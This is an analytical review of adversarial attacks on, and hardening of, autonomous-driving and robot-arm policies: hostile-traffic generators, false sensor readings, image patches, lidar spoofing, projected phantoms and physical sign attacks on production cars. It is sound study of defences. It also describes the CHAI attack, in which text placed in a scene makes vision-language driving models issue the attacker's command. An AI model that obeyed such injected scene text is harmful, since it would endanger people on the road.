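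Slow driving can't explain all the differences in crashes, however. The SAGE-trained policy drove slightly faster than the log-replay policy and completed more of its route in every test, yet it crashed much less. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the gradual increase in difficulty during training. They also say that unrealistic attacks make policies too cautious, which would fit the slow driving of the policy trained with rule-based attacks.

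### The second cross-evaluation

The ADV-0 paper reports a larger comparison. It covers policies trained with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, using five random starts for each, and tested in recorded traffic and against four generators. The table gives average crash rates as percentages. The attacks the paper calls "heuristic" appear to be the rule-based attacks.

| Policy trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks |
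|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT attacks | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0 attacks | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

On these averages, every form of adversarial training reduced crashes in every test, including tests with unfamiliar generators. ADV-0 training worked best in every test. It cut crashes by 8.5 points under its own attacks and by between 7.6 and 9.7 points under the other three, so nearly all of its benefit carried over. It worked better against CAT's attacks than training with CAT did. It also cut crashes in recorded traffic by 5 points. Image classifiers trained to resist attacks usually become less accurate on ordinary pictures, but there is no sign of a similar trade-off here.

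The two middle rows don't fit Nie and colleagues' result, because neither kind of policy had an advantage against the attacks it was trained on. Under heuristic attacks, policies trained on those attacks crashed in 27.9 per cent of scenes, and policies trained with CAT crashed in 26.1 per cent. Under CAT's attacks, the two crashed at practically the same rate.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* nevertheless claims that the baseline methods often perform well against their own attacks and get worse against unseen ones. Its detailed results give little support for this. Six algorithms and two types of attack allow twelve comparisons between a CAT-trained policy and a heuristic-trained one. The policy trained on the attack being tested did better in only three, two of which involve the same algorithm, GRPO. With TD3, each policy did better on the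 attacks the other had trained on.

At most, the figures show that any advantage from training on the attack used in testing was too small to detect, not that such training makes a policy worse at handling that attack. The five runs behind each crash rate typically have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so differences of up to about 4 points between two policies can easily arise by chance. Eleven of the twelve differences are roughly that size or smaller. The exception is TD3 under heuristic attacks, where the CAT-trained policy crashed in 23.7 per cent of scenes and the heuristic-trained one in 30.5. Without TD3, the average gap under heuristic attacks shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.8.

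The averages over six algorithms also obscure cases in which adversarial training didn't help. With GRPO, the heuristic-trained policy crashed in 35.7 per cent of SAGE's scenes, compared with 31.9 per cent for the log-replay policy. With TD3, training on heuristic attacks slightly raised the crash rate under those same attacks, from 28.0 to 30.5 per cent. These differences could also be noise, but a manufacturer uses one algorithm, and an average over six is a poor guide to the policy in its own vehicles.

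With PPO, another of the six algorithms, the heuristic-trained policy again drove overcautiously, completing 58.7 per cent of its route on average, compared with 64.9 per cent for the log-replay policy. Against CAT's attacks, it crashed 27.8 per cent of the time, less than any other PPO policy except the two ADV-0 versions. The policy trained on CAT's attacks crashed 31.9 per cent of the time. With the other algorithms, training on heuristic attacks didn't reduce route completion by more than about a percentage point.

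### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement over home advantage is surprising because the studies use the same simulator and recordings and have the same two corresponding authors. The learning algorithm may explain it. In the later study, the GRPO results alone would have suggested some home advantage, and the TD3 results alone would have suggested the reverse. Nie and colleagues, however, give one crash rate per training method, without a breakdown by algorithm.

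The heuristic attacks may also have differed. When ADV-0's developers compared the generators, the heuristic attacks made a trained policy crash in 69.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 36.8 per cent for CAT. In their cross-evaluation, the attack with that label was the mildest of the four, and even log-replay policies had a crash rate of only 31.0 per cent against it. If the cross-evaluation used a weaker version, policies that trained on it may have had little to specialise in.

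Some of the crashes counted in these 
studies may also have been unavoidable. Every collision in ARC's tests was avoidable, but the constraints in SAGE and ADV-0 mainly keep attacks plausible, for example by requiring vehicles to stay on the road and move like real traffic. A plausible manoeuvre can still leave the other driver with no escape. If, hypothetically, 15 per cent of an attack's scenes were impossible to survive, a drop in the crash rate from 45 to 30 per cent would remove half of the avoidable crashes. Neither study reports the actual share. The raw crash rates may therefore understate what the policies learned, and they make attacks from different generators hard to compare.

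Despite these doubts, the studies agree that hardening against one generator usually gives some protection against the others. The protection also seems to extend to hazards that no algorithm designed. The ADV-0 study tested policies on rare and hazardous scenes from the Waymo recordings, such as those in which two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding. With the surrounding traffic reacting to the ego vehicle, the near-miss rate was 89.5 per cent for log-replay policies, 83.0 for CAT-trained policies, 74.5 for heuristic-trained policies and 63.5 for ADV-0-trained policies. Two path-planning models from other groups also crashed less after training with ADV-0. The crash rate of one of them, PlanTF, fell from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent.

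### Different generators, one kind of adversary

All these generators choose a path for another vehicle. The learned ones, CAT, SAGE and ADV-0, all select or adjust plausible paths that resemble recorded traffic, and SAGE and ADV-0 build on models already trained on such traffic. A policy that learns to brake early for cars drifting towards its lane will probably do better against all four generators, so they may amount to fewer than four independent tests, as with the fog, snow and striped noise in the image experiments.

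The experiments are therefore evidence of partial transfer between generators of one kind, within one simulator and one dataset. ARC and the racing study add evidence about new strategies and unfamiliar driving styles, but none of this work tests a new kind of adversary. In all these attacks, the policy's inputs give the hostile car's true position, apart from ordinary sensor noise, and the ego vehicle's brakes respond to its commands. A policy can learn to keep its distance from an erratic driver without learning what to do when the measured distance is false.

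Some habits learned from hostile traffic might still help. A policy that drives more slowly or leaves larger gaps has more time to recover from a false reading. But a policy that has learned to respond quickly to small movements of nearby cars might respond just as quickly to movements that an attacker has faked. Neither theorems about image classifiers nor more simulations with hostile cars can settle which effect is larger. Extending ADV-0 to attacks on camera images would not be easy either. Its developers say that even using it with a policy that drives from such images may require a simulator whose rendered pictures can be traced back, pixel by pixel, to the objects in the scene, which they call a non-trivial challenge.

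## Driving simulations with corrupted sensors and controls: does protection cross between kinds?

Kuutti and colleagues' hardened car-following policy has learned to cope with hostile lead cars. One could test whether that protection carries over to another kind of adversary by adding 20 metres to the car's radar readings, or weakening its brakes, and comparing its collisions with those of the original policy.

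None of the driving studies described here ran such a test. In *ReMAV*, Sharif and Marijan (2023) attacked a driving policy in two ways but didn't train a defence, so nobody knows whether fixing one weakness would have helped with the other. They trained the policy to drive from a small camera image, recorded its behaviour in ordinary simulated traffic, and used the recordings to estimate when its choice of action was least certain. At those moments they added noise to the image or changed how nearby vehicles behaved. Collisions with vehicles rose by 35 per cent and collisions with pedestrians by 48 per cent.

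The driving studies that train a defence against false sensor data vary the attack only within that channel, so we have to look at simulated robots for evidence across channels.

### False readings at critical moments

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* presents CARRL, a method for hardening a policy that makes an unprotected left turn, in which the car must find a gap in the traffic. The policy receives 26 numbers giving the car's speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of up to six nearby vehicles. It controls only the car's acceleration.

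The adversary can falsify these numbers in at most five steps of an episode, which lasts up to 30 steps. At each step it chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to try to induce in the policy, such as full throttle when another car is about to cross. A gradient search then looks for small changes to the readings that produce this acceleration, changing no reading by more than a limit ε. The adversary earns a reward only for a crash or a similar failure, whereas the policy's reward also depends on its speed.

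Such rare attacks give the policy few examples to learn from. CARRL therefore stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and fills half of each training batch from each store. It also penalises the policy if the acceleration it chooses from the false readings differs too much from the one it chooses from the true readings.

The table compares the collision rates, in per cent, of CARRL and three other policies. PPO is an ordinary learning method, SAC_Lag adds a safety constraint but no adversary, and DARRL trains against false readings at every step.

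| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| SAC_Lag | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
| DARRL | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 |
| CARRL | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 |

CARRL does far better than the others, but its collision rate rises almost ninefold when ε increases from 0.05 to 0.07. Tests that stopped at 0.05 would have shown almost no sign of this.

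DARRL's results are a warning about transfer within a single channel. It trained against false readings, yet it crashed in about half of the episodes when the false readings came only at critical moments. SAC_Lag, which had never met an adversary, crashed less often on average at every attack size. (The difference may be noise, since DARRL's results varied a lot between training runs.)

Protection carried over better from rare attacks to constant ones. The developers removed the limit of five attacks and compared CARRL with a variant that had trained against constant attacks. CARRL collided 26.8 per cent less often than the variant but also succeeded 6.5 per cent less often. Success means completing the turn without a collision, so CARRL must have ended more episodes without either colliding or completing the turn, presumably because time ran out while it was still waiting for a gap. The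 variant did worse than CARRL when there were no attacks. The developers think it had too little practice driving without attacks to learn the basic task.

CARRL was also tested in lighter and denser traffic than it was trained in. The probability of a new vehicle arriving each second was 0.5 in training, and 0.3 or 0.7 in these tests. In the denser traffic, it still succeeded in nearly all episodes at ε = 0.03 and in more than half at ε = 0.07. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on one level of traffic, but the other vehicles still followed the simulator's standard driver model and none was hostile.

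CARRL also drives about 15 per cent more slowly than PPO without an attack. Its lower speed might help against a hostile car too, as slow driving seems to have done in the traffic studies, but the experiments don't test this.

### Noise inside an end-to-end planner

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two camera-based driving systems, UniAD and VAD, to resist attacks. UniAD contains modules that track objects, map the road, predict how other road users will move, predict which space they will occupy, and plan a path. Ordinary adversarial training adds noise only to the images. Zhang and colleagues also add noise to the connections between modules, and choose all the noise to increase the system's combined error. During training, they adjust how much each module's error counts so that no module dominates.

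The table shows UniAD's planning error, which is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded human path over the next three seconds. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of strong attacks that none of the training methods used.

| Attack | No hardening | Trained on ℓ1 noise | Trained on ℓ2 noise | Trained on ℓ∞ noise | Module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
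| ℓ1 noise | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| ℓ2 noise | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.52 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 2.43 | 2.28 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.68 | 2.48 | 2.31 | 1.78 |

Training UniAD on ℓ1 or ℓ2 noise made it worse under the same kind of noise. Both versions lost about 0.3 metres of accuracy on clean images, and any robustness they gained was too small to make up for that. Module-wise training, which uses only ℓ∞ noise, performed best under every attack tested. Its advantage over the undefended planner was large under ℓ∞ noise and AutoAttack, but only 0.01 metres under ℓ1 noise and 0.10 metres under ℓ2 noise. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks did less damage to the undefended planner, so there was less to gain.

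Zhang and colleagues tested four standard forms of hardening on VAD against six attacks, and in 23 of the 24 combinations the hardened planner had a larger error than the undefended one. Module-wise training did better, but the planner trained this way oddly had a smaller error under ℓ∞ noise (0.89 metres) than on clean images (1.08 metres). Either the attacks aimed at something other than the planned path, or one of the figures is wrong.

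These errors, like other comparisons with recorded paths, give little information about crashes. However, Zhang and colleagues report better resilience in closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, including against natural corruption of the images.

The idea of adding noise between modules may matter more than these scores. Stickers, pixel noise and a faulty lens all reach the planning module as wrong information from earlier modules, so a planner that has learned to tolerate wrong information could be safer against all three. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, noise on the connection between tracking and motion prediction contributed more to robustness than noise at any other single point. They tested this with ℓ∞ noise, so whether it helps against stickers is still a guess.

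### Transfer of attacks and transfer of robustness

Transfer of robustness is easily confused with transfer of attacks. Robustness transfers if a model that resists one kind of attack also resists another, while an attack transfers if changes designed to fool one model also fool another.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of attack transfer in *Off the Rails*. They studied four planners that use a neural network to score a fixed list of candidate paths from camera images. Each planner selects the highest-scoring path without separately checking that it is safe. Small changes to the front camera's image could make an unsafe path score highest. DiffusionDrive had the lowest collision rate before the attack, but its rate rose from 1.0 to 38.4 per cent. Across the four planners, collision rates under attack ranged from 25.8 to 50.7 per cent.

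Bouzidi and colleagues then designed one fixed change for each planner and applied it to the others. These changes had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture. They transferred partly among the three of the four planners that belong to the GTRS family and share the same image-processing network. One of these, GTRS-Dense, normally had a driving score of 0.86 out of 1. A change designed for GTRS-DP lowered its score to 0.78, compared with 0.57 for a change designed for GTRS-Dense itself.

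The first of these results does not establish robustness. A tester using only attacks built for other planners might pass GTRS-Dense, although an attacker with access to the planner's own network could do several times as much damage. A manufacturer also can't count on an unusual architecture to protect against attacks built on other models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attacks built on UniAD barely affected the undefended VAD, raising its error from 0.73 to 0.76 metres, but attacks built on VAD nearly doubled UniAD's error, from 1.08 to 2.12 metres.

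*Off the Rails* also has some evidence on whether robustness transfers. GTRS-Aug, the third member of the family, was trained on altered images to make it less sensitive to changes in its input. In one recorded drive, a printed-looking patch pasted onto another vehicle lowered its score by 10 per cent, compared with 15 to 26 per cent for the other planners. Pixel noise lowered it by 73 per cent. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the training gave partial protection against patches that doesn't extend to pixel noise.

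The first half of that claim is doubtful, though the second half is well supported. The collision rates for that drive are all multiples of one twelfth, so it probably contained about a dozen scenes. Over all the drives tested, the patch lowered GTRS-Aug's score by 7.4 per cent, more than twice as much as for the other two GTRS planners. The altered images seem to have given little protection against either attack.

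General-purpose filters didn't do much better. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's input images reduced the share of its score lost to the attack from 58 to 33 per cent. For the GTRS planners, smoothing, colour changes and added random noise made little difference, and in one case the noise made the attack slightly more harmful.

### Robot arms and the other channels

None of these studies tests a vision-language driving model, which takes written instructions as well as images. However, similar models control robot arms, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on one of them, π0, in *RobustVLA*. The model receives two or three camera images and an instruction such as "put the bread on the plate", and returns a short sequence of movements. The researchers tested it in simulation under 17 disturbances to its movements, images, surroundings and instructions.

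Three hardened versions of π0 were trained, one on the most harmful small errors in its movements, one on disturbed inputs, and one on both. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged here from the paper's results for the individual disturbances.

| Disturbance in the test | No hardening | Trained on movement errors | Trained on disturbed inputs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements (5 types) | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
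| Camera images (6 types) | 62.6 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3 types) | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3 types) | 80.9 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 |

Protection crossed in one direction only. Training on disturbed inputs raised success under movement errors by 4.0 points, about half the gain from training on movement errors themselves. Most of the 4.0-point gain came from a single disturbance, a constant bias in the movements. Training on movement errors did not improve average success with disturbed images.

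Guo and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that robustness aimed at one channel can also benefit others. They point out that training on movement errors helped with dead pixels in the image, where success rose from 20.8 to 40.8 per cent. But the same training lowered success by 9 points when the image was rotated and by 11 when it was shifted. Whether training on one channel appears to help or harm another therefore depends on which corruption is tested.

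None of the hardened versions had trained against an outside force on the arm. Under this disturbance, success rose slightly, from 37.1 per cent to 39.0 with training on movement errors, 37.9 with training on inputs and 40.8 with both.

Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, a defence against visual distractions, and found that it gave no improvement outside vision. This is only weak evidence that protection doesn't cross between kinds. BYOVLA paints over distracting parts of the image rather than retraining the model, so there is no reason to expect it to help with a faulty motor.

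Other studies of robot arms suggest that robustness in one channel is a poor guide to robustness in another. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested several models under 22 disturbances and found that they had different weak points. One model, UniVLA, did worst with disturbed vision, while another, AVA-VLA, did worst with false readings of the arm's own position. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that altering the instructions hurt most models less than expected, and gives evidence that they relied on the instructions less than people had assumed. A policy can resist attacks on a channel by ignoring that channel. A car that ignored its radar would be unaffected by false radar readings, but it also couldn't use the radar to detect obstacles.

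Robustness seems to transfer better between physically similar disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that applied disturbing forces, then tested them with changed mass and friction. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) disturbed the robot's commands instead and obtained policies that coped with uncertain mass. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) reports similar success when mass and friction changed together. An unexpected push, a weak motor and a heavier body all change how the robot moves in response to a command, so a policy can correct for each in much the same way.

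Protection has limits even among physical changes. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that its policy adapted less well to a change of body shape, and attributes this to training data that contained no such changes. On the sensor side, *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) cites work by Korkmaz in which policies trained against adversarial observations could still be sensitive to disturbances designed without reference to the policy.

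### Errors, feedback and time

Unlike a classifier's answers, a driving policy's actions change what it sees next, which can make its errors either better or worse.

Suppose that each step adds an error *d* to the car's position and that the policy's corrections leave a fraction *a* of the error from the step before:

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+d$$

If *d* is 1 metre and *a* is 0.8, the error levels off at *d*/(1 − *a*) = 5 metres. With no correction at all, *a* is 1 and the error reaches 30 metres after 30 steps. If the policy overreacts and makes each error larger, *a* is greater than 1 and the error grows exponentially. (These numbers are invented.)

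*DeepMimic* (2018) shows how well feedback can work. Its simulated human figures learned to run, walk and do backflips without being pushed during training, yet the running figure could still recover from a forward push of 720 newtons lasting a fifth of a second. *DeepMimic* suggests that this robustness came largely from random variation in the figure's own movements during training, which would have forced it to practise recovering.

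Errors can also grow over the course of a task. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, movement noise of 2.5 per cent of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4 per cent, and noise of 5 per cent made it fail completely. They cite a result from learning theory that the errors of a policy trained only on recordings can grow with the square of the task's length, because the policy hasn't learned to recover when a mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar. A policy that learns by acting can practise recovery, so its errors grow only in proportion to the length. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes the same pattern for disturbed images and instructions, where early mistakes build up until the task fails.

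The damage also depends on timing. *LIBERO-MOR* found that delaying a robot's commands did more damage than dropping some of them, in every model tested. A policy can make up for a missing command at the next step, whereas a delay makes every correction late. In the left-turn experiments, at most five false readings raised PPO's collision rate from zero to 82 per cent, because a car in the middle of a junction has little time to recover.

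On the other hand, a policy can still act well when its vision is disrupted. Motion blur lowered π0's success rate only from 96.0 to 93.7 per cent, although π0 had no defence against it. When Bouzidi and colleagues altered images to disrupt the internal features of DiffusionDrive's vision network as much as possible, its collision rate rose only from 0.99 to 1.02 per cent. Their test only scores a path planned from a single moment, so it doesn't show whether small errors would build up over a longer drive.

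Feedback also helps to explain why protection may fail to cross between channels. At 30 metres per second, the car-following policy aims for a gap of 60 metres. If its brakes are weak, the gap shrinks, the radar shows this, and the policy brakes harder. If the radar adds 20 metres to every reading, the policy settles at a true gap of 40 metres because the radar reads 60. Feedback relies on the sensors, so it can correct a fault in the controls but not one in the sensors themselves. The quick reactions that might do harm when movements are faked would therefore help when the brakes are weak.

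Memory could help with both corrupted sensors and corrupted controls. Schott and colleagues cite research in which networks that process a sequence of observations were more resilient, because one false reading counts for less and because the sequence can show that the vehicle has started to respond differently. If the radar gap jumps from 40 to 60 metres in a tenth of a second while the relative speed stays at zero, a policy that stores the last reading has enough information to reject the new one. The car-following policy receives only the current three numbers, so it would accelerate. If the radar had been wrong by 20 metres from the start, even a policy with memory would have no jump to detect.

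## Trials on real vehicles and the record of new kinds of attack

All the driving experiments described so far took place in simulators or on recorded data, and the experimenters chose the attacks. The published record offers a different check. If a developer had tested a vehicle against every attack known in a given year, how soon would someone have published a new one?

### Seven attacks from 2018 to 2025

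The table gives a published example of each attack, in date order. Not all of these examples were the first of their kind. Petit and colleagues, for example, reported experiments on cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as early as 2015.

| Year | What the attacker changes | Channel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A traffic sign | Objects in the camera's view | The detector misses the sign or reports one that isn't there |
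| 2019 | Laser light returning to the lidar | Lidar signal | The vehicle detects an obstacle that doesn't exist |
| 2020 | An image projected into the scene | Light in the camera's view | The vehicle treats the image as a real object |
| 2021 | The road surface | Objects in the camera's view | The vehicle steers out of its lane |
| 2021 | An object in the road | Camera and lidar together | The vehicle misses the object with both sensors |
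| 2023 | The movements of another car | Traffic | The vehicle leaves its lane or hits something |
| 2025 | Written text in the scene | Camera's view, interpreted by a language model | The model issues the attacker's command |

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving systems, notes that a 2017 paper argued there was no need to worry about adversarial attacks on object detection in autonomous vehicles. The following year, two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera-based detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) showed that attackers could hide signs from a detector and make it detect signs that weren't there. Tests with pixel noise would have been a poor guide to this threat, because a planner can react very differently to noise and to a patch that looks printed, as one did in *Off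 the Rails*.

A list of altered signs would in turn have left out the false laser returns in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019). Hardening a camera network against stickers would not have helped, because the network doesn't process lidar data. The list would probably have left out the projected images in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi and colleagues, 2020) too. A better sign detector will recognise a projected stop sign more reliably, so the vehicle needs a way to check that the sign is a solid object.

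Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, altered the road surface and made lane-centring software steer the car out of its lane. A test of sign recognition couldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't measure where the car steers. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors at once, which could defeat a defence that compares the two to detect an attack on either one.

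These judgements are based only on what each test measures and what data each defence uses. Running an old defence against a new attack would give much better evidence.

### Ordinary-looking manoeuvres

ACERO, the tool by Song and colleagues that searches for innocent-looking manoeuvres, has better evidence behind it. In the CARLA simulator, it controls one car near a vehicle running openpilot or Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The hostile car must obey traffic rules and avoid crashing. In 7,000 runs, the victim broke a safety rule 341 times, and in 73 per cent of those cases it hit another vehicle, a person or a fixed object.

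Song and colleagues sorted these cases into 28 distinct attacks and looked for the cause of each. In 13, the hostile car had blocked the victim's view. In 10, the software misjudged what was in view. In one of these, Autoware mistook a stopped police car for the moving hostile car, predicted that it would turn away and drove into it. In the remaining 5, perception was correct but the planner made a mistake.

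Hardening a camera network against stickers doesn't let it detect what another car blocks from view, and it doesn't correct a planner that makes mistakes despite having the right information. A developer who based a test list on the security research of 2021 would probably have missed the planning errors. Shen and colleagues report that more than 86 per cent of the work they surveyed targeted perception, and none targeted prediction or planning.

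AV-Fuzzer, an older tool from 2020 that tests for hostile traffic, did better, finding 7 of the 28 attacks. It supports only two of the study's seven driving tasks, car following and reacting to lane changes, which account for 12 of the attacks. It missed 5 of those 12, partly because it can't make fine adjustments such as steering within a lane.

ACERO's attacks are also fairly fragile. When Song and colleagues added errors of up to 5 per cent to the hostile car's controls, the attacks worked only about a quarter of the time. The simulator had no automatic emergency braking, which would have prevented some of the collisions. One planning failure disappeared when they changed a badly chosen setting in Autoware.

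### Text that gives orders

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading text in front of systems that use a vision-language model. One was DriveLM, which answers a chain of questions about the scene before it acts. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8 per cent of cases against DriveLM. On a real robotic vehicle, which was not a production car, the best success rates were at least 87 per cent.

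Burbano and colleagues say that this attack isn't possible against simpler perception networks, so testers of an older car could correctly have left it off their list. If the manufacturer later added a language model, the car would become vulnerable to this kind of attack.

However, a tester who followed research on general vision-language models could have foreseen the attack and tried it on a car, because researchers had already misled those models with text in digital images. Test platforms don't always include attacks known from neighbouring fields. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that offers 23 digital attacks, 10 physical ones and hostile traffic. The platform supports three driving models built on language models, but misleading text doesn't appear in the description. Users can add new attacks once they know of them.

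A car also can't ignore all writing. In edited street scenes in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove past a "Road Closed" sign. With a defence that judged whether each message was relevant, the model ignored the advertisement and drove straight ahead. These examples don't show how often the defence would misjudge a real sign.

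### How often do new kinds appear?

The table shows six new attacks in the seven years after 2018, or about one every 14 months. The rate would be much higher if every variation counted as new. *PHANTOM* (2025), for instance, claims the first physical attack whose effect depends on the viewing angle.

If an attack must use a new channel to count as a new kind, the rate is much lower. Road patches, projections and text all act through the camera's view, as altered signs do, and the attack on two sensors combines channels already known. That leaves only false lidar returns and hostile manoeuvres as new channels. But the channel alone is too coarse a category for designing tests. The camera attacks interfere with different tasks, such as recognising signs, finding the lane and following written instructions, and a good result on one task doesn't show that the system will do well on another.

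### From a road patch to the steering

An attack on perception does harm only by changing how the vehicle drives. In *WIP*, a short paper from 2021, Liang, Jiao and colleagues therefore traced the road-patch attack through each stage of openpilot's lane centring. They used a simulator, not a real car.

Openpilot's camera network estimates the two lane lines, its confidence in each line, and a path for the car to follow. The planner averages the lines and the path, giving the lines more weight when confidence in them is high. A controller then calculates the steering angle.

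Confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch, before the car began to drift. The planner therefore relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had bent to the left. The controller followed this plan, and the car moved more than a metre sideways into the opposite lane. It returned to its own lane after the patch. On a highway, a deviation of about 0.74 metres is enough to cross the lane boundary.

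An invented example shows how much the planner matters. Suppose the lane lines are correct but the predicted path is 2 metres too far left. If the planner gives the lines 90 per cent of the weight and the predicted path the rest, the planned path is 0.2 metres off. If it gives the lines only 20 per cent, the planned path is 1.6 metres off. Relying on the predicted path is sensible when the lane markings have faded, but here it made the attack more effective.

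In a follow-up study, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues used the drop in confidence to trigger a defence. When confidence is low, their system switches to a second network that estimates its own uncertainty. The planner then keeps to more cautious lane boundaries, and the controller adapts the speed. This cut the sideways deviation by 55 to 90 per cent in tests on a simulator and a public dataset.

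Jiao and colleagues tested the method only against the road patch. They believe it can also work against other attacks that make perception uncertain. That may be right, but an attack that bends the path while the network stays confident would not trigger the defence.

Measuring the effect on driving can also make an attack look less dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier result in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time and still had no effect on the complete driving system. Shen and colleagues tested attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole vehicle. An attack's success rate against a detector is therefore weak evidence of whether the vehicle is safe.

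### Sign attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in this case a car's sign recognition. Jia and colleagues (2022) and Sato and colleagues (2024) later each tested attacks on a single vehicle model, so their trials can't show whether the attacks work on cars in general.

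In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four of these five production models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which results belong to which brand.

On the roof of a parking structure, the researchers drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both, which gives five pairings of car and sign. They tried three published attacks, each prepared on two academic models, and ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

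| Attack | Success reported against unfamiliar academic models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both were against the same car's stop-sign recognition and worked in all three runs. The academic results were also a poor guide to how the attacks would rank on real cars. FTE, by far the best attack on academic models, failed against every car, although Jia and colleagues had reported that it worked on a commercial vehicle.

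Poor copying is unlikely to explain why the attacks failed. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because nobody had released the code, but their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models the attacks were designed for. The cars also recognised the unaltered signs every time, and they can't have taken those signs from a map, because the team had put them up only for the test.

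### Why the cars resisted, and why one didn't

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its position. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove on. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work continuously during the approach, because the car stores the sign after one brief detection.

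They put this into a formula for the chance that a hiding attack works on the whole system:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here *d* is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, which is split into *n* segments, and $f_i$ is the attack's success rate in segment *i*. The car drives at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so. If it has five chances and the attack works half the time on each, the probability that the sign stays hidden is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

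The same memory helps an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, because that attack only has to work once. With the same numbers, it succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. For the SIB attack on unfamiliar academic models, the formulas give success rates of 12.4 per cent for hiding a sign and 64.2 per cent for making one appear. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the cars. If the calculation holds there, the memory protects against attacks that hide signs but makes attacks that create false ones more effective.

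Memory only partly explains the trial results. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that failed does remember stop signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune detection differently for different signs, but couldn't inspect the software to check.

The low speed may also have made the cars look more robust. A car that can detect a sign from 50 metres has about 22 seconds to memorise it at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. Suppose the car needs one second to memorise the sign and the attack has a 90 per cent chance of working in each second. By the formula above, the sign stays hidden in about 9 per cent of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 68 per cent at 30. The trials therefore don't show that the same attacks would fail at normal speeds.

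Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four. They also measured what the car displayed, not whether it stopped. They reported their findings to the manufacturers, and a software update could make any of these cars more or less vulnerable.

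Even so, this is the best evidence here on production cars, partly because the team tested other people's attacks. Researchers who develop an attack have good reason to adjust it until it works and little reason to publish if it never does. Of the 53 papers in Shen and colleagues' survey, 48 presented new attacks and only 8 presented effective new defences. Published successes are probably better evidence of which failures are possible than of how often they will happen.

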